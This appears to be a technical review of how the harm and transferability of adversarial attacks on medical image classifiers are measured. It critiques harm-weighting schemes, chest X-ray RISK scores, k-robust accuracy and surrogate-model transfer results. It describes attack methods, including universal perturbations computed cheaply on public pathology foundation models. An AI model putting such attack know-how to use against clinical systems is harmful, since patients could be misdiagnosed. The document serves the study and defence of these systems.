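*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of medical advice from language models, using written cases without images. Twenty-nine physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9, with three raters for each action. Leaving out an action rated 7, 8 or 9 counted as mild, moderate or severe harm respectively, as did recommending one rated 3, 2 or 1.

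The benchmark weights mild, moderate and severe harm 1:8:24. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations and chose the lowest weights at which small changes hardly affected the ranking of the models. That is sensible for a leaderboard, but the weights don't come from measurements of harm, so they aren't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

The raters' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% concordance, but they count any three ratings that span no more than three points as concordant. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore qualify, even though they mean mild, moderate and severe harm respectively.

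In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), clinicians sorted 259 misguided recommendations, which the study then showed to language models, into five harm classes from the World Health Organization: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Two clinicians independently rated 114 of them and agreed on 78.1%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.716. It rose to 0.805 with linear weights and 0.881 with quadratic weights, which give partial credit for near agreement, so most disagreements were probably between neighbouring classes.

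The classes have an order but no numbers, so someone would have to add weights before calculating an expected cost. Even neighbouring classes can then reverse a ranking. By the definitions that Lopez and colleagues used, mild harm needs at most minimal intervention, such as further investigation or minor treatment, while moderate harm needs more, such as an additional procedure. An unnecessary skin biopsy could arguably be either. With the 1:8:24 weights and a missed cancer counted as severe, the total costs of the two attacks in the earlier example would be:

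| Unnecessary biopsy counted as | Attack A, 30 false alarms | Attack B, 5 missed cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30 | 120 |
| Moderate | 240 | 120 |

The studies also handle disagreement between raters in opposite ways. Wu and colleagues count a harm as severe only if all three raters call it severe, and otherwise move it down a class. Lopez and colleagues use the more severe class when two raters disagree. For a harm on the border between moderate and severe, that choice alone can change the cost from 8 to 24.

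Of the three studies, only *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) tested transferred attacks. The targets were medical vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, compared each model's answers before and after an attack and rated the altered answer from 1 (still correct and safe) to 5 (likely to cause a serious diagnostic error). The average ratings for three attacks were 3.94, 3.3 and 3.1. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters, was 0.82, but the paper doesn't explain how it was applied to three.

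The ratings include failed attacks, which score 1, so the average combines success and severity much as expected cost does, and it hides the same details. An average of 3 could mean that every answer was mildly misleading, or that half were harmless and half dangerous. The scale also underweights severe errors, since a serious error is only twice as far above the harmless score of 1 as a mildly misleading answer. Ghosh and colleagues also had the models classify 100 chest X-rays, but counted any wrong class as a successful attack and did not rate the harm.

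*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) gives severity levels for confusing one traffic sign with another. The levels come from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a system can fail and rates the consequences. For example, misreading a speed limit of 20 as 70 is rated more dangerous than confusing two kinds of crossing sign. The risk of each failure is its probability multiplied by its severity, and the sum of these risks is an expected cost.

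Gao and colleagues used the results to decide how to weight three networks in a joint vote, which they tested against the single-step attack and projected gradient descent. Besides accuracy and a safety score, they reported the number of high-severity errors. A separate count like this lets readers see how many of the worst errors occurred without accepting anyone's severity weights.

### Which patients the attack affects

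A cost matrix assigns one cost to each pair of classes, regardless of the patient. But the same error may harm some patients more than others. Missing an early melanoma may do more harm than missing an advanced one, because the early one could still have been cured. It may also do less harm, because a doctor may catch it at the next visit. Averaging over patients doesn't bias the result if the attack affects all of them equally, but attacks succeed more easily on borderline images, and errors may harm those patients more or less than the rest.

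Suppose missing a melanoma costs 4 for half of the patients and 16 for the other half, and the matrix uses the average, 10. If attack B hides five cancers, the true cost is 20 if they are all in the first group and 80 if they are all in the second, but the matrix gives 50 in both cases. The cost of attack A's 30 false alarms falls between 20 and 80, so which attack is worse depends on which patients B affects. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by rating each action for a particular case, which takes far more work than filling in a matrix.

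The share of test images that show disease affects the expected cost, as it does the success rate. If the target classified every image correctly before the attack and a share $m$ of the images show disease, the expected cost is

$$\Delta\bar{C} = m\,r\,\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{miss}} + (1-m)\,\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{alarm}}.$$

Take the earlier example of an attack that hides 50% of disease and causes false alarms in 10% of healthy people, and another with the two rates swapped. With $r = 10$, their expected costs are:

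| Share with disease | Mostly hides disease | Mostly causes false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.35 | 0.53 |

The attack that hides disease is worse on a balanced test set but not in a screening programme where 5% of people are ill. The break-even ratio for these two attacks is $(1-m)/m$, where $m$ is the fraction of people who are ill, so it is 1 in the balanced set and 19 in the screening programme. If a study reports the two rates separately, each hospital can calculate the severity for its own patients.

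### Errors that a clinician catches

The formulas so far assume that every wrong answer harms the patient. Failure mode and effects analysis normally includes a third factor for the chance of detecting a failure before it does harm. Gao and colleagues left it out because a car responds to its cameras in real time, but in a hospital a clinician may review the answer first.

When nobody checks the classifier's answers, the break-even ratio is 6. If clinicians catch 80% of false alarms before the biopsy but only 20% of missed cancers, attack A's harm falls to 6 and attack B's to $4r$, so B is worse whenever $r$ exceeds 1.5. If they instead catch 20% of false alarms and 80% of missed cancers, the harms are 24 and $r$, and the break-even ratio rises to 24.

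Researchers have little evidence about which pattern is more realistic. Zhou and colleagues pointed out that invisible noise leaves a tumour visible. But a clinic that uses a classifier to save time may not look closely at images the classifier labels healthy. Wu and colleagues warn that accurate systems encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, and that time pressure weakens human review. Yet in their randomized study of 101 physicians, those who used an AI assistant often left its good recommendations out of their plans, so doctors don't simply copy its output. Lopez and colleagues did not measure how the models' harmful recommendations affected clinicians' decisions.

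## Risk scores for chest X-ray classifiers

One public family of chest X-ray classifiers covers 18 findings, so a matrix rating the harm of mistaking each finding for another would need 306 entries, and nobody seems to have asked clinicians to fill one in. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2022, published at a workshop in 2023), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues proposed a RISK score that estimates the danger of each error from the dataset itself. They assumed that two diseases are dangerous to confuse if they rarely appear on the same X-ray. They also proposed k-robust accuracy, a measure for images that show several diseases at once.

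### Sixteen earlier papers

Ghamizi and colleagues began by reviewing 16 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers, published from 2018 to 2021. Every paper used a single dataset. Nine tested only binary classifiers, nine tested only one architecture, and eleven tested only white-box attacks. Almost all measured accuracy, success rate or AUC, and only one included a confusion matrix, which shows which diseases the model mixed up.

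They argue that a plain success rate is misleading for X-rays because one image often shows several diseases, some mistakes are worse than others, and the people who label the images disagree. The evidence for disagreement is strong. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) examines images that other groups relabelled from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) dataset of 112,120 X-rays. In one relabelled set, three raters failed to agree on "airspace opacity" in 10% of images. For pneumonia, the original labels matched another group's with an F1 score as low as 10%, where 100% is perfect agreement. When labels are this doubtful, an attack that changes a model's answer may have changed it from wrong to right.

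### What counts as a success

When each image has several labels, researchers also have to decide how much of the classifier's output must change for an attack to count as a success. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Tsai, Lin and Lee, 2023) counts any change in the set of labels. The attack in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) aims to make the classifier wrong about every disease the patient has. Tsai and colleagues also interviewed a chest doctor, who cared only about cases where the model labels a diseased patient as normal.

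For a patient with fluid around the lung (effusion) and a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis), the three rules give different results:

| Answer under attack | Any change | Every disease missed | Called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, atelectasis and nodule | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Effusion only | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Nodule only | Success | Success | Failure |
| No finding | Success | Success | Success |

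The rule for counting an attack as successful may explain a disagreement in the literature. Ghamizi and colleagues write that multi-label classifiers are much easier to attack than single-label ones, so binary tests make models look too robust. *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reports that multi-label classifiers are harder to attack, but it used targeted attacks, which had to produce a particular answer. If an attack flips each of 14 labels independently with a probability of 5%, it changes at least one label on 51% of images but flips both labels of a patient with two diseases only 0.25% of the time.

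The "any change" rule also affects which errors an attack produces. If an X-ray shows one disease, the attack can stop once that disease's probability falls below the threshold, and the patient then counts as normal. Tsai and colleagues found that on the multi-label NIH data, their single-pixel attack changed classifications from diseased to normal more easily than from normal to diseased. On their single-label datasets, the opposite was mostly true.

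### k-robust accuracy

Ghamizi and colleagues give partial credit instead. Let $T_k$ be the top $k$ true labels of an image and $P_k$ the $k$ labels to which the model gives the highest probabilities under attack. The score for the image is

$$\mathrm{acc}_k = \frac{|T_k \cap P_k|}{k},$$

and k-robust accuracy is the average over all images. Suppose an X-ray shows effusion, atelectasis and infiltration (a vague term for shadowing in the lung), and the model's top three labels under attack are effusion, atelectasis and nodule. The model has recovered two of the three, so the score at $k=3$ is 2/3. A success rate that required the whole set to be right would count the image as a complete failure.

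The measure ignores the thresholds that turn probabilities into a diagnosis, which is a serious problem. If an attack lowers the probabilities of the three diseases to 0.09, 0.07 and 0.06 and leaves all others below 0.05, the score is a perfect 1. With thresholds of 0.5, the clinic would receive a report of a normal chest.

It also needs at least $k$ true labels. An image with one disease has no second or third true label, so software that sorts the ones and zeros will fill the remaining places with arbitrary absent diseases, because the zeros are tied. A normal image has no true label, and 60,361 of the 112,120 NIH images have no finding. Ghamizi and colleagues drew 5,120 test images at random and don't mention excluding the normal ones. Setting $k$ to the number of diseases on each image, and scoring normal images separately, would avoid the ties.

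Ghamizi and colleagues also recommend the measure for uncertain labels, but these labels need recoding first. CheXpert marks a finding as 1 if present, 0 if absent and −1 if uncertain, so sorting the raw codes would rank an uncertain finding below an absent one.

### Transfer between six models

For the transfer test, Ghamizi and colleagues used six DenseNet-121 networks. Five were each trained on a single dataset (NIH, CheXpert, Spain's PadChest, MIMIC or RSNA), and the sixth was trained on a combination of datasets. They attacked NIH images using projected gradient descent with 25 steps and a perturbation budget of 1 level out of 255. For each target, the table gives the range of results with the other five models as surrogates, along with the white-box result. Higher figures mean a more robust target.

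| Target's training data | k=1, transfer | k=1, white-box | k=3, transfer | k=3, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 15.7–15.8% | 13.8% | 21.6–21.8% | 21.4% |
| CheXpert | 1.3–1.4% | 1.6% | 6.1–6.4% | 6.3% |
| PadChest | 9.0–10.0% | 8.3% | 34.9–35.4% | 34.9% |
| MIMIC | 8.0–8.5% | 8.2% | 27.0–27.5% | 27.9% |
| RSNA | 7.1–7.3% | 8.1% | 26.1–27.6% | 21.2% |
| Combined | 2.3–2.5% | 4.8% | 36.1–36.8% | 32.1% |

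Averaged over all six surrogates, the NIH model is the most robust at $k=1$, with a score of 15.4%, and the combined model is the most robust at $k=3$, with a score of 35.6%. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the NIH model is ten times as robust as the CheXpert model, and that earlier reports of 100% success against chest X-ray classifiers are "far from true". They think the higher scores at $k=3$ show that most models still give the correct labels high probabilities.

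Some of that rise is automatic, because a model that ranked the 18 labels at random would score 5.6% at $k=1$ and 16.7% at $k=3$. The NIH model's 21.6% at $k=3$ is only slightly better than chance, and the CheXpert model is worse than chance at both values of $k$.

### The missing clean figures

The choice of surrogate has little effect on the scores in these results. For any given target, changing the surrogate moves the score by less than one percentage point at $k=1$ and by at most 1.6 points at $k=3$. Either the attack transfers equally well from every surrogate, or it barely transfers at all and the scores are close to what the targets would get on unaltered images. The k-accuracies on unaltered images would show which is true, but Ghamizi and colleagues report only that every model had an average AUC above 0.79.

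That figure can't substitute for k-accuracy, because AUC measures how well a model ranks different images for one label, while k-accuracy depends on how it ranks the labels for one image. Suppose a model gives every image a nodule probability of 0.6 to 0.7 and a hernia probability of 0.2 to 0.4, and each probability is always higher for images with the disease than for images without it. Its AUC is a perfect 1 for both labels, but its top label is always "nodule", so its accuracy at $k=1$ is 0% on patients who have only a hernia.

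The clean k-accuracies don't seem to be published anywhere else. Cohen and colleagues, who first trained models of this kind, also give AUCs. The study isn't a chapter of Ghamizi's thesis, *Multi-objective Robust Machine Learning For Critical Systems With Scarce Data* (2022). An earlier version of the study, *Requirements And Threat Models of Adversarial Attacks and Robustness* (2021), is available only on request.

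The second explanation, that the attack barely transferred, fits the published numbers better. For the combined model at $k=1$, accuracy was twice as high under the white-box attack as under the transferred attacks, which would be strange if the transferred attacks were causing the low accuracy. Ghamizi and colleagues also found that raising the budget from 0.5 to 4 levels increased accuracy at $k=1$ from 3.84% to 8.06%, but lowered it at $k=3$ from 34.56% to 13%. They suggest that 25 steps were too few for the larger budget.

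A simpler explanation is that the model's top label was nearly always wrong to begin with, and a stronger attack sometimes replaced it with a correct one. The paper doesn't name the model, but the numbers fit the combined model. Its accuracy at $k=1$ would then be about 2.4% under transferred attacks, 3.8% under a white-box attack of half a level, 4.8% at one level and 8.1% at four. At $k=3$, the corresponding accuracies would be 36%, 35%, 32% and 13%. For both values of $k$, accuracy under transferred attacks is what an attack of almost no strength would produce.

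### Labels that a model never learned

Untrained outputs may explain why a model with a decent AUC puts the wrong label first so often. The models come from *TorchXRayVision* (2021), an open-source library of chest X-ray datasets and classifiers. Each has 18 outputs, even if its training data had fewer labels. On the library's download page, PyPI's *TorchXRayVision*, the developers warn that the untrained outputs "will predict randomly".

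CheXpert has no labels for infiltration, mass, nodule, emphysema, fibrosis, hernia or pleural thickening. Infiltration is the most common finding in the NIH dataset, and the only finding in 9,547 of its images, so the CheXpert model is at a large disadvantage on NIH images. The RSNA model was trained only on pneumonia and lung opacity, and lung opacity isn't an NIH label. Ghamizi and colleagues describe RSNA as having the same labels as the combined dataset, but this doesn't match the library's own list.

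An untrained output that happens to be high can exceed every trained output and make the top label wrong on every image. The tenfold gap between the NIH and CheXpert models may therefore mostly reflect which labels they learned. Changing the test images also changes the ranking. Under white-box attack, the NIH model scored 13.8% at $k=1$ on NIH images, 34.4% on CheXpert images and 3.3% on PadChest images.

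Ghamizi and colleagues also conclude that mixing datasets makes models less robust. In the transfer results, the combined model is less robust at $k=1$ but ranks first at $k=3$.

### Building the RISK score

k-robust accuracy counts every lost label equally. RISK is meant to add severity, in four steps:

1. Count how many NIH images show each pair of diseases together.
2. Invert the counts, so that rare pairs get high values, and normalize them. Call the result $C$.
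3. Find the model's most probable label for the unaltered image, $t$. Row $t$ of $C$ is then the vector of improbable labels for that image.
4. Multiply each entry in that row by the model's output for the same label under attack, and add up the products.

If $M_j$ is the model's output for disease $j$, the score is

$$\mathrm{RISK} = \sum_j C_{tj}\, M_j(x^*).$$

The risk score is high when the attacked model assigns high probabilities to diseases that rarely accompany its original prediction. Ghamizi and colleagues don't specify the normalization, or how they handle pairs of diseases that never occur together, whose inverse co-occurrence would be infinite.

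Suppose a dataset covers three diseases and the model's original top label is infiltration. Infiltration appears with atelectasis on 40 images and with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with air around it) on 10. The inverses of these counts are 0.025 and 0.1. Dividing each inverse by the larger one gives risk scores of 0.25 for atelectasis and 1 for pneumothorax, and infiltration itself gets 0.

| Image | Infiltration | Atelectasis | Pneumothorax | RISK |
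|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Attack A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Attack B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Attack C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Attacks A and B both replace the top label, so they count equally as successes. But B has nearly three times the RISK because its new label, pneumothorax, occurs less often alongside the original label than A's new label does.

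The risk score uses the model's answer before the attack as its starting point, not the patient's disease. If the model had mislabeled a pneumothorax as "infiltration", an attack that corrected the label to "pneumothorax" would get a high score.

### An attack aimed at improbable labels

Ghamizi and colleagues then designed an attack to raise RISK. It is a version of projected gradient descent that pushes the model's outputs towards the vector of improbable labels. They ran it with three loss functions, which gave similar results. The table shows the results for binary cross-entropy.

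| Model | k=1 | k=3 | RISK |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 2.69% | 12.43% | 0.17 |
| CheXpert | 1.19% | 8.19% | 0.19 |
| PadChest | 0.19% | 16.50% | 0.27 |
| MIMIC | 0.69% | 1.75% | 0.24 |
| RSNA | 0% | 0% | 0.24 |
| Combined | 3.00% | 11.12% | 0.26 |

When the attack aimed at improbable labels, the NIH model's accuracy at $k=1$ fell to 2.69%, compared with 13.78% under the untargeted white-box attack. The combined model's accuracy at $k=3$ fell to 11.12%, compared with 32.12%. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that choosing improbable targets makes attacks more successful.

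That may be right, but they don't give the perturbation budget for this experiment. If it was larger than the 1 level used before, that could explain the difference, since an untargeted attack with 4 levels had already reduced accuracy at $k=3$ to 13%. The CheXpert model was also an exception, scoring slightly better at $k=3$ under the new attack (8.19% instead of 6.28%).

The RISK values, which lie between 0.17 and 0.28 across all models and loss functions, are hard to interpret because none are given for unaltered images. In the three-disease example, the unaltered image already scores 0.18 because the model gives some probability to every disease. Without a baseline, a RISK of 0.27 could come from a dangerous attack or from a model whose outputs are always high, a problem that untrained outputs would worsen.

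### Correlations and p-values

Ghamizi and colleagues claim that no existing measure correlates with RISK, and that existing measures therefore miss this kind of danger. They base this on Pearson correlations across batches of images from all the models. They report a p-value below 0.001 for every correlation except the one between RISK and accuracy at $k=3$.

These p-values contradict the claim. A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if no correlation existed, so a value below 0.001 is evidence that a correlation exists. By that standard, RISK *is* correlated with every other measure tested except accuracy at $k=3$.

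Ghamizi and colleagues may have meant that the correlations are weak, but they give neither the coefficients nor the number of batches. With 1,000 batches, a correlation of about 0.10 would give a p-value of 0.001, although it would explain only 1% of the variation. With 100 batches, the correlation would have to be about 0.32 to give the same p-value.

Across the averages for the six models, RISK under the cross-entropy attack correlates at about 0.55 with cross-entropy error, 0.36 with mean squared error, −0.36 with accuracy at $k=1$ and 0.02 with accuracy at $k=3$. Six points are too few to establish any of these correlations, but they provide no evidence that RISK is unrelated to the other measures.

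The measures disagree about which model is best. The RSNA model ranks first on cross-entropy error and mean squared error, yet none of its top three labels was ever right. This supports Ghamizi and colleagues' more modest claim that the choice of measure can change which classifier looks most robust. But a measure can disagree with the others because it is wrong, so the case for RISK depends on whether rare pairs are in fact dangerous.

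### Whether rare pairs are dangerous to confuse

The argument for the assumption is that finding one disease can help a doctor diagnose others that often occur with it. If a model misses fluid in the lung tissue (edema) but reports "effusion", the doctor might still look for edema, which often accompanies effusion, and find it. A report of an unrelated disease would lead the doctor to look for the wrong thing.

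The assumption fails when an attack hides disease, the error that matters most to the doctor whom Tsai and colleagues interviewed. In the three-disease example, attack C lowers every output to 0.05, so the patient appears healthy. Its RISK is the lowest in the table, below even that of the unaltered image, because "normal" isn't one of the diseases in the matrix and the outputs being multiplied are all near zero. Hiding disease would therefore score as harmless, and adding an implausible disease as dangerous.

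Findings that often occur together can also need quite different treatment, yet RISK rates confusing edema with effusion, or consolidation with atelectasis, as mild. According to *C²A* (2026), which counts uncertain findings in CheXpert as present, 51% of X-rays with edema also show effusion, and 64% of those with consolidation also show atelectasis. Edema from heart failure usually calls for drugs that remove fluid, whereas a large effusion may need draining with a needle. Consolidation, in which something other than air fills part of the lung, often comes from pneumonia and calls for antibiotics, which don't treat atelectasis (lung collapse) caused by a blockage.

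In the same data, the co-occurrence rate of two findings depends on which one is taken as given. Atelectasis appears in 64% of consolidation cases, but consolidation appears in only 41% of atelectasis cases. A matrix of co-occurrence counts is symmetric, so it doesn't capture this difference.

Counts also make any rare disease look dangerous. Suppose 5,000 images show atelectasis, and 1,000 of those also show effusion. Only 100 images show hernia, and 50 of those also show effusion. Effusion accompanies hernia in 50% of cases and atelectasis in only 20%, but the inverse count for hernia is 20 times as high. Disease frequencies in the library's datasets do vary widely, with 1,881 positive labels for hernia and 156,156 for effusion. Dividing by each disease's frequency would correct for this, and perhaps the unspecified normalization does so.

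Sometimes a pair is also rare only because of how the dataset was labelled. The labels in *ChestX-ray8* (2017), the first version of the NIH dataset, came from language-processing software that searched radiologists' reports for keywords. A radiologist who writes "pneumonia" may see no need to add "infiltration", so two names for the same shadow could look like an improbable pair. Nodules and masses differ mainly in size, and some of the library's datasets combine them into one label.

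*Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, 2023) found little or no agreement between the NIH labels and expert readings of the same images for pneumonia, edema, consolidation, emphysema, fibrosis and pleural thickening. Errors in these labels carry over into every pair that includes one of them. Inverting the counts amplifies the errors, because a pair with two images gets twice the value of a pair with four, and a couple of labelling mistakes can account for that difference.

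RISK also depends on the dataset. *Enhancing Network Initialization for Medical AI Models Using Large-Scale, Unlabeled Natural Images* (2023) lists pneumothorax in 0.4% of images in the Vietnamese dataset VinDr-CXR, 4.7% in the NIH dataset and 10.3% in CheXpert. The RISK of confusing pneumothorax with infiltration could therefore differ widely between these datasets, even though the harm to a patient is the same.

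### Treatment and disease families

Ghamizi and colleagues mention two other ways to judge severity but tested neither. One is similarity of treatment, which counts an error as mild if both diseases lead to the same care. This is closer to what matters to the patient, and it would separate edema from effusion. Like a cost matrix, it would need clinicians' judgement, but grouping 18 findings by treatment is much less work than rating 306 pairs.

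The other approach is to group diseases into families. Radiologists commonly use four patterns: consolidation, interstitial disease (which affects the tissue between the air sacs), nodules or masses, and atelectasis. Confusing two diseases in the same family would count as a mild error. This is a small class tree, with the usual weakness that one family can contain findings with very different risks. For example, a harmless scar and an early lung cancer can both appear as nodules.

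Ghamizi and colleagues also distinguish misses, in which the correct disease isn't among the most probable labels, from misinterpretations, in which the top label leads to a wrong diagnosis. RISK covers only misinterpretations. Adding a "no finding" class with its own penalties would cover misses, as would separately reporting how many diseased patients the model labels normal.

The interviewed doctor would consider no other errors, since they tend to lead to further tests that reveal them. But this is only one doctor's view, and a pneumothorax that a model labels as atelectasis could become an emergency before those tests.

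### RISK for transferred attacks

Ghamizi and colleagues seem to have measured RISK only in white-box tests. They report results for one model at a time, with no separate surrogate, and compare these with earlier figures in which the surrogate and target were the same. These results therefore don't show whether an attack aimed at improbable labels on one chest X-ray model produces those labels on another. It may not, because targeted attacks made on a single surrogate usually transfer badly, and this one has to push up to 17 outputs towards particular values.

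Measuring it would be easy, because the score needs only the target's outputs. With $M$ as the target and $t$ as its top label before the attack, the RISK that a transferred attack adds is

$$\Delta\mathrm{RISK} = \sum_j C_{tj}\,\big[M_j(x^*) - M_j(x)\big].$$

In the three-disease example, attack A adds 0.13, attack B adds 0.65, and attack C subtracts 0.11. Subtracting the clean outputs removes the baseline problem, but the score still mishandles missed disease, as the negative result for attack C shows. Replacing $C$ with a matrix based on treatment, with a row and a column for "no finding", would fix this.

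Later researchers appear not to have used or revised the score. Scopus, a citation database, lists two citations of the paper by Ghamizi and colleagues. *CoRPA* (2025), which creates adversarial chest X-rays with a generative model, uses the attack success rate and mean average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks images for each disease. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* reports AUC.

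## Transfer risk when the attacker's model is unknown

Success rates, distortion scores and expected costs all describe a transferred attack made on a particular surrogate. A hospital doesn't know which surrogate an attacker will use, so it has to test several and combine the results. Each way of combining them relies on an assumption about the attacker.

### Averages, worst cases and percentiles

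Write $r_s$ for the success rate against the hospital's model of examples made on surrogate $s$, and $w_s$ for the probability that the attacker uses that surrogate. The average rate is

$$\bar{r} = \sum_s w_s\, r_s .$$

An ordinary mean weights every tested surrogate equally, as if the attacker picked one at random from the tester's list. The worst case, $\max_s r_s$, assumes that the attacker finds the best surrogate on the list. The 90th percentile is the lowest rate that at least 90% of the surrogates don't exceed, so up to a tenth of them can have higher rates.

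Suppose a tester makes adversarial examples on ten surrogate models. Examples from the two that share the target's pretrained weights fool the target on 80% of images, and examples from the other eight fool it on 5%. The tester then adds ten more unrelated models, whose examples also fool it on 5%.

| Summary | 10 surrogates | 20 surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 20% | 12.5% |
| 90th percentile | 80% | 5% |
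| Worst case | 80% | 80% |
| Mean, if the attacker has an even chance of using a matching model | 42.5% | 42.5% |

The target is just as vulnerable as before, but its mean and 90th percentile have improved. Maho and colleagues found that a randomly chosen surrogate did worse than a query-based attack, but this result has the same limitation, since few attackers would choose a surrogate at random.

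Even the worst-case transfer rate across individual surrogates can understate the risk if the attacker uses several. If adversarial examples made with one surrogate fool the target on 30 of 100 images, and those made with another fool it on a different 30, the worst-case rate is 30%, but an attacker who can submit both versions of each image succeeds on 60 of the 100.

A tester can avoid choosing weights by reporting each kind of attacker separately. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) defines eight cases by whether the attacker and the victim share a data source, an architecture and a class balance. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) drops class balance, which leaves four cases. Both papers treat a complete match as a white-box attack, which is too coarse for medical classifiers. Finlayson and colleagues' skin classifier held up much better against attacks from a separately trained model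 of the same design than against a white-box attack.

### Pretraining, data and architecture in three medical tasks

The main medical evidence on how surrogates differ comes from *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. Bortsova and colleagues used 88,702 retinal photographs to detect referable retinopathy, 112,120 chest X-rays to detect 14 findings, and 327,680 patches of lymph node tissue to detect the spread of breast cancer. Their target and surrogate models were Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121.

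The main tests used a perturbation budget of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. Shuffled perturbations of that size lowered the AUC by at most 0.01. The table shows the AUC of targets that started from ImageNet weights, averaged over two attacks and both target architectures.

| Surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
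| Pretrained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pretrained, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Not pretrained, same architecture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Not pretrained, different architecture | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Mean of the four surrogates | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

Adversarial examples from the best-matched surrogate made the retinal classifier rank practically every diseased eye below every healthy one, while those from the worst-matched surrogate reduced its performance by only 0.08. The retinal and chest X-ray classifiers have almost equal mean results but very different worst cases.

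Shared pretraining did not always help the attacker. When neither model was pretrained and the architectures matched, the AUC was 0.44 for retinas, 0.48 for X-rays and 0.41 for tissue. On tissue, adversarial examples transferred better between models without pretraining than between pretrained models. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that pretraining had improved accuracy most on retinas and not at all on tissue, and suggest that networks which gain more from ImageNet also retain more of what they learned from it. This explanation is plausible but rests on three tasks. In a later test with small training sets, pretraining slightly increased transfer on tissue even though it still didn't improve accuracy.

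To test how training data affects transfer, they split each dataset in two by patient and trained surrogates on either the half used to train the target or the other half. None of these models was pretrained.

| Surrogate's architecture | Surrogate's training images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No attack) | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | Same as the target's | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
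| Same | Other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same | Half of the other half | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | Same as the target's | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | Half of the other half | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

When the two models had the same architecture, training them on different patients weakened the attack substantially. On X-rays and tissue, changing the architecture weakened it more, and changing the patients as well made little further difference. The two training sets were halves of the same collection, so data from a hospital with its own patients and scanners might differ more from the attacker's.

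But keeping training data private may do little to protect a pretrained model. Bortsova and colleagues also trained targets on a tenth of one half of the data, about 3,900 retinal photographs, and attacked them with surrogates trained on the other half. The pretrained retinal classifier's score fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same architecture and to 0.45 when it had a different one. With matching architectures, the pretrained X-ray classifier's score fell only from 0.69 to 0.58, and the pretrained tissue classifier's from 0.79 to 0.73.

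They recommend that developers of security-critical systems disclose less about their design and, where performance allows, avoid ImageNet pretraining, popular architectures and public data. These precautions can greatly reduce performance. Without pretraining, the retinal classifier trained on a small dataset resisted the attack almost perfectly, but its AUC was only 0.61 even before the attack.

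### Public foundation models

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else trained on a huge collection of images. An attacker can often download the same network. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps an attacker, using 352 classifiers of everyday images built on 21 public pretrained networks. They compared about 20,000 pairs of surrogate and target models, with both models in each pair built on the same network.

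Their simplest attack does not use the classification task. It changes the image to turn the public network's internal representation as far as possible from its original direction. On average, this worked at least as well as attacking a surrogate trained with the target's exact recipe. Attacks transferred easily when the target's developer had trained only the final layers, and much less well when the developer had retrained the whole network.

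Retraining every layer is not a dependable defence, though. Bortsova and colleagues started from ImageNet weights and apparently trained the whole network, but their retinal classifier still fell to 0.00. Arakelyan and colleagues also report that their attack beats a strong query-based one, but they allowed the query-based attack only 10 queries per image, and they say such attacks need at least 1,000.

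Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar attack to medical images in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*. They used 900 tissue images and one foundation model, UNI2-h, to compute a single noise pattern that can be added to any image. This took about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card. They then added the pattern to new images and tested simple classifiers that sort images into nine tissue types, with each classifier built on a different foundation model.

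| Target's foundation model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (the surrogate) | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.4% | 48.7% |

The accuracy in the first row is close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine types. The attack is realistic because it never used the classifier on top of UNI2-h, so an attacker who knew only which public model a hospital had built on could have computed the same pattern. An attacker who guessed the wrong public model would still have seriously reduced accuracy.

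Alternating between several foundation models while computing the adversarial pattern made it affect the other models more broadly and evenly. A tester who tries only one surrogate model at a time would miss this effect.

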